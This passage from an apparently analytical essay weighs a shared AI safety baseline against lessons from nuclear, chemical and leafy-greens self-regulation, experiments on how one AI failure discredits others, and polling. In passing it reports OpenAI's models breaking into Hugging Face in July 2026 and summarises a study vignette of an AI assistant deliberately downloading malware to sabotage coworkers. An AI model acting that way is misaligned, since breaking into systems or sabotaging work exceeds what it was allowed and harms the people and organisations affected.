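The race models are even narrower. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its two players are identical and cannot influence how fast safety knowledge grows. Fudenberg and Koh also take the pace of safety research as given. Such models cannot test one of the better arguments for a shared baseline, that firms would learn faster if they pooled tests and incident reports. They also assume simple decision rules. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests frontier language models in a similar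 race game and finds that they make more extreme choices than people do, which suggests that one rule may not describe every player.

The literature also treats legislation and accidents separately. The forestalling models leave out accidents, and the race models leave out legislators who overreact to them. A real incident would change the cost of campaigning, the intensity of the race and the value of membership at once, and these effects might offset or reinforce one another.

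The example's most important assumption was that the public and legislators would blame eleven firms for the failure of one. Tirole's model explains why they might, if they cannot tell the firms apart. Whether people do generalise from one AI system's failure to the others can only be established by observing them.

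## Experiments on whether one AI failure discredits other AI systems

Researchers have tested whether people generalise from one AI failure by giving them a short account of it and then asking about an uninvolved system. The accounts concern benefit calculations and office work rather than catastrophes. The results show fairly clearly that people generalise from one AI system to others, but they show much less about whether people generalise from one AI company to others, which a careful developer needs to know.

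### A mistake in Arkansas and a judgement about Kentucky

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In one study, participants read an article adapted from a real news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm doing the same job for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a person doing that job. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

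The gap was again about half a point both in a nationally representative American sample and among people who had trained or worked in technology. Each of these gaps is about 0.35 standard deviations. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The other studies found effects between 0.32 and 0.99 standard deviations, the largest for an algorithm that a police department used to prevent child abuse. In three studies, people who read about a failed algorithm were also less willing to apply for public services that used an algorithm, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations.

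Longoni and colleagues call this effect algorithmic transference and attribute it to people seeing AI systems as more alike than human beings. When they asked 502 people how similar the algorithms or employees doing such work across the country were to one another, algorithms scored 5.60 and employees 4.46. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in failure predictions. But participants predicted failure before rating similarity, so their predictions may have influenced their ratings. Knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question quiz, made no detectable difference to how much people generalised.

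A later study gives stronger evidence for the explanation, because it changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. They gave the second algorithm a rating of 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. People who did not read this gave it 5.28. Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants gave a rating of 5.39 to a second algorithm that decided alone, but only 4.30 to one that assisted a person who made the final decision. The effect was weaker among people who felt comfortable with new technology.

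None of these studies included a comparison group that read about no failure. They measure how much more people expect a second algorithm to fail than a second person, but do not show how much reading about the first failure changed those expectations. Some participants may have distrusted algorithms from the start, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a general distrust should have persisted among participants who were told about the contractors. Participants who were not told may also have assumed that Arkansas and Kentucky bought the same software, which would make their inference reasonable.

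### From one assistant to all AIs

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the missing comparison with humans. Participants read about either an AI or a human office assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted coworkers' work and got many of them scolded. In the other, the assistant followed the usual procedure to download software it needed.

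Participants then rated both the assistant and the group it belonged to. They rated how likely each was to act badly, for example by doing something illegal against orders, how likely each was to act well, and how much moral concern each deserved. In the first experiment, 720 people rated either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. In the second, 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal and rated AIs in general and humans in general.

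The table shows the ratings for acting badly, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows each rise in standard deviations, estimated from the published standard errors.

| Group that participants rated | After the neutral act | After the sabotage | Rise | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 | about 0.9 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 | about 0.7 |
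| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 | about 0.8 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 | about 0.1 |

In the first experiment, blame spread to both kinds of assistant, and the difference between them could have been chance. In the second, it spread from the AI Ezal to all AIs, but not from the human Ezal to all humans. The other two scales showed the same pattern. For example, moral concern for AIs fell from 4.28 to 3.65, while the small fall for humans was not statistically significant. Manoli and colleagues call this spread moral spillover. The difference between AIs and humans was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in the bad-conduct ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

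Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act badly than humans in general (3.61 against 4.15). The double standard was that a single case changed their opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humans. This may be because people have known many good and bad humans but have much less experience of AI. If so, spillover should shrink as the public gets to know different systems. However, technology workers in the Arkansas-style studies generalised about as much as everyone else, which is a reason to doubt this.

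The AI Ezal's own rating for acting badly was 2.79 points higher after the sabotage than after the neutral act, and the rating for all AIs was 1.10 points higher, so roughly two-fifths of the damage spread to AIs in general. That fraction might not hold elsewhere. The second experiment named the assistant, widened the group and asked everyone about both AIs and humans, so it is unclear which of these changes stopped the spread among humans. Each experiment also excluded about 18% of recruits, largely because they misidentified whether the assistant was human or AI, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than ordinary readers of the news.

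Someone who experiences an AI failure is closer to the position of a customer choosing between products than someone who only reads about one. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed a survey experiment on whether seeing one algorithm perform poorly puts people off unrelated algorithms. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes such an effect but credits a different team. In its account, people who had used several algorithms for forecasts and categorisation became less willing to use the others after one did badly.

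### AI systems and AI companies

The closest evidence on whether one company's failure discredits others is a supplementary study of 299 people by Longoni and colleagues. Participants were told that an algorithm, a person or a brand had made the same errors in unemployment benefits, then judged how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. The gap between algorithm and brand was 0.71 standard deviations, and participants mostly assumed that people were behind the brand's errors. Blame may therefore spread further when the public hears that "an AI" caused an accident than when it hears that a particular company did. But the study did not compare two AI companies, so it cannot show how much blame for an OpenAI failure would spread to Anthropic.

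Earlier research that Longoni and colleagues cite found that a brand loses less esteem when an algorithm causes harm than when a person does, because people hold the algorithm less responsible. If both findings hold, the company at fault might escape some of the blame while careful, uninvolved rivals take on more, which would make free riding more tempting. But the findings come from separate experiments and may not hold together in a real scandal where reporters name the company every day.

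Research on consumer brands also suggests that a scandal spreads more readily from a company that people consider typical of its category. A problem with Burger King's meat, for example, can lower opinions of Wendy's. If the same is true of AI, and people see large developers as typical, an accident at OpenAI or Google could harm start-ups more than an obscure start-up's accident would harm either company. Small firms may therefore have at least as much reason to demand care from large firms as large firms have to demand it from small ones, although the usual argument for a baseline focuses on careless small firms.

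None of the experiments described here directly tested whether a safety baseline protects the companies that follow it, so the idea that a visible standard limits the spread of blame is still a conjecture. In a direct test, participants would learn of an accident at one AI company and then answer questions about a second. The experimenters would vary whether the second company had a safety certificate or a well-known brand, and whether it followed the same standard as the company at fault.

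The contractor result offers some support for the conjecture, since information about differences protected the second algorithm. But it also suggests a problem with a shared baseline, which makes firms more alike. If the company at fault held the same certificate as its rivals, the accident could discredit the certificate and everyone who holds it. Publishing audits of each company, the remedy that follows from Tirole's model, would avoid this better than a shared certificate.

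Small developers would find it harder to set themselves apart. A start-up whose product runs on the same model as the one that failed cannot honestly claim to be different, and customers may be right to judge it by that failure. It could have a person make the final decisions, as in the oversight study, but that would lose much of the labour saving its customers pay for.

### Opinion polls before and after the July 2026 hack

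Polls from before and after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show how opinion changed, although they cannot isolate the incident's effect. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who want more regulation of AI rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. The share who placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose much more, from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October.

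Other measures hardly changed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had earlier found 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026, so the large shift came before the hack. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI also rose between those two dates, from 69% to 74%.

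Support for some specific rules was already so high that an incident could not have raised it much. The University of Maryland found 81% in favour of a government test for decision-making AI programs in 2024, and 79% in a later survey. The rise in AI's priority is therefore more interesting than the six-point rise in support for regulation. In the forestalling model by Maxwell and colleagues, higher priority would count as a lower cost of campaigning for a law.

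However, the timing does not clearly show that the hack made AI a higher priority. AI's priority rose by four points between December and August, and by another ten between August and October. By then a midterm election campaign was under way, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) attributes AI's prominence in the campaign to data centres and fears of job losses. The hack was also one of several security breaches. The hack may have had a delayed effect, or given candidates a good example for a campaign they would have run anyway.

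An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a news report of the hack to a random half of respondents and asking everyone about regulation. None of the polls above did this. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance, but a described risk differs from an actual accident. Even a clear result would measure only attitudes. Participants in these studies do not have to draft a law, weigh its costs or face lobbyists, and a legislator who shares their alarm may still lack the votes. The studies of share prices after chemical accidents have a similar limit because they measure investors' expectations.

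The attitude that an incident changes also matters. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while trust in technology firms had no significant association with support. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a baseline would do little to reduce demand for new laws if it improved the industry's reputation without making AI seem less dangerous.

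The public is also sceptical of rules that the industry writes for itself. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% said that industry-drafted regulations are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% said that they mainly protect the public. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, while 21% included AI companies. Developers would probably get more public credit for a baseline if they let such experts check it.

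## Nuclear power, chemicals and leafy greens: shared standards after accidents

American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and salad growers each set up a shared safety standard after an accident. Their records are long enough to examine who joined, who enforced the rules, and whether new laws followed anyway. They also provide a way to study whether an industry keeps to a common standard for decades after a disaster and whether the standard makes it safer, which polls and experiments cannot show.

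### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the radioactive releases were too small to have any detectable effect on health. A presidential commission nevertheless called for strict new federal standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the commission's report.

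Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor joined INPO, and none has left. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main history of INPO, describes how utilities that had kept to themselves before 1979 united against the threat from unsafe operators among them. They had seen that threat in their own share prices. Research cited by Barnett and King found that electric utilities as a group lost market value after the accident.

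INPO inspects each site about every two years. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling, a team of about 20 people studies plant data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site, and then takes a week or two to write and review its report. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that inspection only. The team watches operators work in a simulator and examines maintenance, training and management. INPO avoids checklists, which it thinks would encourage people to tick boxes. It also matches industry salaries, so it has not had the shortage of experts common in government inspectorates.

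INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and reveals every grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulates the plants with a 1 in front of everybody. Around 2011, about 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and most of the rest had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

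INPO does not make the grades public, arguing that staff would stop speaking frankly to inspectors if it did. Secrecy may also help sustain the system, as Tirole's model would suggest, because operators of plants with a 1 would have less reason to worry about other plants if customers and voters could see the grades.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the industry, charges less to cover a site with a good INPO grade. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing the operator's cover. In 2011 the insurer could look at the ratings in INPO's office but not take copies. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), members now instruct INPO to give the insurer their evaluation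 reports.

INPO's other support is the regulator, the NRC. If INPO finds that a plant has broken a federal rule, it tells the utility to report the violation and makes sure the NRC is told if the utility does not. INPO can also take a complaint to a member's board of directors and suspend its membership.

The best-known test of these powers came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO tried letters, meetings and extra inspections. Eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission treats the episode as the moment INPO proved its power. The episode also shows that peer pressure can work slowly, since at least three years passed between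 the first reports and the dismissals. The order that closed the plant came from the government.

American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. It is unclear how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing.

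Critics doubt that the inspections are tough enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for a lack of rigour at some plants and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024. It also says it is finding it difficult to meet its goal of halving the number of significant equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level.

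#### What the regulator imposed anyway

INPO did not prevent tighter regulation. According to an older NRC account, Three Mile Island affected nuclear regulation more than any other event in history. The NRC placed at least two resident inspectors at every site, required plants to report serious events immediately, and rewrote its emergency planning and operator training rules. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) adds that instructions from Congress and from within the agency prioritized the safety of existing reactors over new ones.

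INPO did soften or delay some requirements. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, which spares utilities from reporting twice. The effect was clearer in training, where Congress directed the NRC in 1982 to set requirements and the agency relied on INPO's accreditation programme instead of issuing a binding rule. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough, and the NRC issued a rule in 1993. INPO's programme had delayed the rule by about a decade, although accreditation remained an accepted way to comply.

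Some critics think the regulator conceded far more. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes stricter enforcement after the accident, then pressure from Congress to loosen it in the 1990s. Regulatory backlash can therefore fade, even where Romano would expect a crisis law to be hard to undo.

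NRC oversight may be weakening again. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, NRC officials have proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40% to meet Trump administration goals. INPO has never had to work alongside a weak regulator, so nobody knows how much authority it would keep if the cuts went ahead.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas. Barnett and King put the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000, and other estimates are higher. Public opinion of the whole chemical industry, already poor, got worse. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that people who lived within a few miles of a chemical plant could tell companies apart, while everyone else judged the industry as a whole.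 This is some evidence that familiarity limits spillover, which the experiments on AI left open.

Canadian producers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain activities but did not set targets for results. A company had to have a waste-reduction programme, for instance, but could decide how much waste to cut. King and Lenox point out that an effort to save office paper might have qualified.

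Enforcement was weak, and one of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress every year on a form that the chief executive signed, and no outsider had to check it. Antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

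Membership was also narrow. About 130 of the industry's roughly 1,500 firms took part in 1990, and 160 in 1996, although members owned about a third of the plants. Members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms. This matches the worked example of one large firm and ten small ones, in which only the large firm had enough at stake to join alone. Members also polluted more than firms of similar size making similar products, so they may have had more need of help or of protection from criticism.

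#### Pollution

King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used reports of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each type of product and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release, then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level. Each firm's score combined the scores of its plants.

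Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox looked at whether firms changed after joining or leaving. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, though they found no sign that it helped. Toxic releases from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to a large improvement among its members even if the programme had caused none of it.

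One weakness of this comparison is that members may have reported their releases more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. But a later study using a different method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the kinds of firm that chose to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of progress.

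#### Accidents

Bhopal was an accident, however, and a programme that failed on routine pollution might still have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. There were 304, according to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

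In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. But firms with dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore used the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which they expected to affect its decision to join but not its accidents. Federal law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so a firm with a large share would face little extra cost from the programme's pollution code and would gain publicity by joining.

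On this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A simpler method, which matches each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, gives a much smaller figure of 0.66, or a fall of about 30% when set against members' actual accident rate. Even this smaller effect would avoid $180 million in losses a year.

The smaller estimate is more plausible. The larger one implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The evidence for it is also weak, because chance could produce a result this strong up to one time in ten even if the programme had no effect, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But the smaller estimate may understate the benefit, because matching adjusts only for differences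 that researchers can measure and may miss hidden dangers at members' plants.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why a programme might improve safety but not pollution. Preventing accidents lowers a firm's insurance and liability costs, and much of it requires only managers' attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so firms gained little by releasing less. If this is right, AI developers in a voluntary scheme would be more reliable about protecting their own assets, such as model weights, than about running expensive tests for harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

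After the critical studies, the association reformed the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members had to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how accidents changed at members' and non-members' plants after this requirement. They found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

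This result casts some doubt on the idea that audits can make up for a weak baseline. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists impartial evaluation among the features of successful programmes, along with outside pressure from governments or campaigners. Serious accidents are rare, so Li and colleagues could have missed a modest improvement. Auditors may also have certified the right paperwork but missed the hazards.

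#### Share prices

The programme's clearest success was with investors. Barnett and King used a sample of 735 firms to study 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how the shares of other firms with chemical operations moved over the next five days, compared with the movement predicted from the rest of the market.

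Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the adoption of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After the adoption, the loss was negligible. Barnett and King tested whether the loss had shrunk because memories of Bhopal had faded, and found no evidence that it had. The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least certain, because only about 4% of their observations come from that period.

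Non-members gained as much as members, because the benefit depended on which firm had the accident. After 1989, an accident at a member firm did less damage to all the other firms. About 130 firms were therefore paying to protect the whole industry, and they kept doing so even though the others could benefit without contributing. This is also evidence against the worry that a shared certificate could spread blame when one holder fails. In chemicals, membership reduced that spread, at least for accidents far smaller than Bhopal.

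Barnett and King suggest that communication explains the result. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and coordinated their response to accidents, so outsiders learned less from a fire or leak. Together with the pollution studies, this supports the critics' main fear about self-regulation, which is that an industry can repair its reputation without becoming much cleaner, and investors may reward it for doing so.

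#### The laws that came anyway

The programme's origins were partly defensive. Basta, writing in the trade press, reports the view that the industry wanted "to head off an avalanche of regulation", though Basta is impressed by what the programme later became. If that was the aim, the programme came too late to prevent the first new law. In 1986, three years before the American industry adopted Responsible Care, Congress required companies to help plan for chemical emergencies and to publish their toxic releases. In 1990, the year after adoption, Congress required plants that handle dangerous chemicals to have accident prevention plans, and created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents. These laws imposed substantial requirements, though they might have been stricter without the programme.

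### Leafy greens after the 2006 spinach outbreak

In September 2006 bagged spinach from California spread a dangerous strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. By the FDA's count, 205 people fell ill and three died. The agency advised Americans not to eat fresh spinach while it looked for the source, so growers with clean fields lost their market too. Barnett and King note that sales of all salad products fell. The industry had reason to expect an outbreak, because the FDA had written to it in 2004 and 2005 about earlier ones linked to lettuce and other greens.

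The industry responded within months by setting up the California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement in 2007, under a state law that lets farm businesses agree to common rules. Handlers, the companies that buy, pack and ship the crop, can choose whether to sign, but the rules are legally binding on those that do. Members promise to accept greens only from farms that follow set practices, such as testing irrigation water and keeping fields away from livestock. By the agreement's own figures, members account for about 99% of California's leafy greens.

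The inspectors work for the state's agriculture department, and the handlers pay for them through a charge on each carton. Some visits are unannounced. A handler that breaks the rules can lose its certification, which supermarkets and restaurant chains may demand before they buy. Using state inspectors gives the scheme an independence that INPO and the original Responsible Care lacked, although the industry still drafts the standard.

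Outbreaks continued. In spring 2018, romaine lettuce from the Yuma region, where Arizona handlers had a similar agreement, made 210 people ill and killed five. Investigators found the outbreak strain in water from an irrigation canal. The growers' rules on testing water were meant to prevent such contamination but had not. The two states' agreements later required farms to treat water from open sources before spraying it on crops close to harvest.

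It is hard to say how many illnesses the agreement has prevented. Comparing outbreak counts from before and after 2007 would be misleading, because health agencies have become much better at linking scattered illnesses to one source. There is also no useful comparison group, because nearly the whole industry has joined.

#### The federal law and its exemption for small farms

The agreement may have helped to stop a state law. Dean Florez, a California state senator, introduced bills in 2007 for compulsory rules on leafy greens, and they failed while the industry was setting up its own scheme. The federal Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required the FDA to write safety standards for growing fruit and vegetables, which the agency completed in 2015. Outbreaks from peanut products and eggs, as well as spinach, had added to the pressure for the Act.

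Congress largely exempted many small farms from the produce standards. A farm qualifies if its food sales average less than $500,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and it sells more than half of its food directly to consumers, or to shops and restaurants in the same state or within 275 miles. It must still give customers its name and address. The FDA can withdraw the exemption from a farm that it links to an outbreak.

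The industry's agreement was stricter with small farms than the law because it had no exemption based on size. A small farm that sold to a member handler had to meet the same standard as a large one. A start-up that hopes a private baseline will spare it a burdensome law may find the private rules at least as strict, since large buyers need to protect their reputations and have little reason to make allowances for small suppliers.

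The usual argument for the exemption is that safety rules carry fixed costs and a small farm can harm only a few people. The condition about local sales supports that argument, because it limits how far contaminated food can travel. A size threshold for AI developers has no such safeguard, because a start-up with almost no revenue can publish an open model that anyone in the world can download. Legislators could copy the provision that lets the FDA withdraw a farm's exemption after an outbreak, but by then the developer's model might already be on thousands of computers.

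### How the three compare with each other and with AI

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Leafy greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | Every operator (26 utilities in 2011, 22 now) | About 160 of 1,500 firms in 1996 | Handlers of nearly all of California's crop |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Members assessed themselves until outside audits began | State government inspectors |
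| Main sanctions | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, suspension | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote | Loss of certification |
| Regulator in the background | The NRC, which can close a plant | Environmental and workplace agencies | The FDA and the state |
| Did safety improve? | Greatly, but the cause is unclear | No benefit for pollution, probably some for accidents | Unclear, and outbreaks continued |
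| What happened to the law | Much stricter at once, with some rules delayed | New laws in 1986 and 1990 | State bills failed, federal law in 2011 |

None of the three industries avoided new legislation. The nuclear and leafy greens schemes delayed particular rules, and the chemical programme may have done so too. These cases give developers little reason to join a baseline mainly to escape legislation after a disaster.

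Judging by the table, schemes may work best with few members, outside inspectors and a powerful regulator. King and Lenox draw a similar lesson from INPO. They cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and add that nuclear power involved fewer companies and less competition than chemicals. Because nuclear power had all these advantages together, the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

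Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a few firms run complex systems, the worst accidents would be rare and very large, and most of the expertise is in the industry. However, in 1979 most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators approved, so a utility lost no customers by teaching its neighbour to run a safer plant. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and guard their methods. When the oil spill commission considered an INPO for drilling, witnesses raised the same problem of trade secrets and warned that methods and equipment varied too much from place to place. An inspection every two years would also miss most AI models, since developers replace them within months. Still, competition does not always prevent cooperation. Some American utilities now compete, and INPO reports that they still share safety information.

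An AI body modelled on INPO would also be expensive. INPO's budget of about $110 million is roughly $5 million per member, more than many start-ups raise in total. INPO bases its dues on the number of plants and reactors a member owns. An AI body could base dues on computing power or revenue. Large developers, which have the most to lose from a backlash, would then pay most of the cost.

Responsible Care is closer to what AI developers have had so far. Leading laboratories publish safety policies in which they choose their own targets, much as chemical companies did, and many smaller firms make no such commitment. Evidence from the chemical industry gives reason to doubt that such commitments change much unless somebody checks the results. It also suggests that large customers could get small firms to comply. Chemical companies buy a great deal from one another, and Barnett and King cite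 accounts of large firms making their suppliers comply, though they found only anecdotes.

Leafy greens are the better comparison for start-ups that build on other companies' models, because in AI the influence would run mostly from supplier to customer. A few model suppliers and cloud companies stand between many start-ups and the computing they need, just as a few handlers stand between many farms and the supermarkets. The suppliers and cloud companies could require incident reports or basic testing as a condition of access, so a start-up could not free-ride without losing that access. These requirements would not reach developers that publish or adapt open models on their own machines, much as a farm selling from a roadside stall bypasses the handlers.

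### A selected sample

People study these three cases because each had a famous accident followed by a lasting scheme. Industries whose schemes collapsed or never started get less attention. The oil spill commission gives two examples of failure. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market, and the commission's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities that had fought federal rules on coal ash adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

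Promises made after a disaster can also lapse unnoticed until the next one. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in 1989, companies pledged large sums for research on cleaning up spills. The commission found that they had forgotten those commitments by the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010.

Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. Such industries may be more motivated than most, or harder to make safe, so the results of their codes may not carry over to a newer industry whose products many people use every day.

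Selection also affects the evidence about results. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law had required both member and non-member chemical plants to publish their toxic releases from 1987 onward. They doubted that anyone could repeat the test in most other industries. AI developers that join a baseline will have the same difficulty proving that it works unless firms outside it must also report their incidents.

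## What post-incident laws cost small and large firms in other industries

The nuclear, chemical and salad industries all faced new laws despite their shared standards, so a firm deciding whether to join such a scheme needs to know what a law would cost a firm its size. Evidence from American laws passed after scandals or accidents suggests that small firms pay less in total than large ones but more as a share of sales. Legislators often exempt the smallest firms, which can leave the heaviest burden on those just above the cutoff.

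### Fixed costs and the firms in the middle

A small American importer considered selling a handmade German doll around 2020. The required safety tests would have cost at least $2,350, and the importer expected to sell no more than 100 dolls, so testing would have added at least $23.50 to the cost of each. A company selling 100,000 dolls of one design would pay about two cents a doll for the same tests. The importer decided that the doll was not worth importing. The example comes from *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, a 2021 staff report by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for toys and household goods. The staff treat a cost above 1% of revenue as potentially significant. A $25 toy must sell more than 800 units a year to keep the cost of even a $200 test below 1% of revenue.

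Across the American economy, mid-sized firms spend a larger share of their wages on compliance than the smallest or largest firms do. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used data on workers' jobs to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33% for 2002 to 2014. In the published version of the paper, Trebbi and Zhang report that the share is highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it is 47% greater than at the smallest firms and 18% greater than at the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, firms with about 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

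The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three possible causes of this pattern: fixed costs, rules that become stricter with size, and uneven enforcement. A growing firm takes on new duties at each size threshold. Once most rules apply to it, further growth spreads their cost over more workers. The smallest firms may therefore have low costs because many rules exempt them, though any rule that does apply weighs on them heavily, as the doll importer found.

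The estimates probably miss some of the burden on small firms. They leave out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, whom a company of ten people may rely on. A brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but those averages may not hold for very small companies. The estimates also leave out firms that closed or never opened because of a rule, since those firms have no wage bill to measure.

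### Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron

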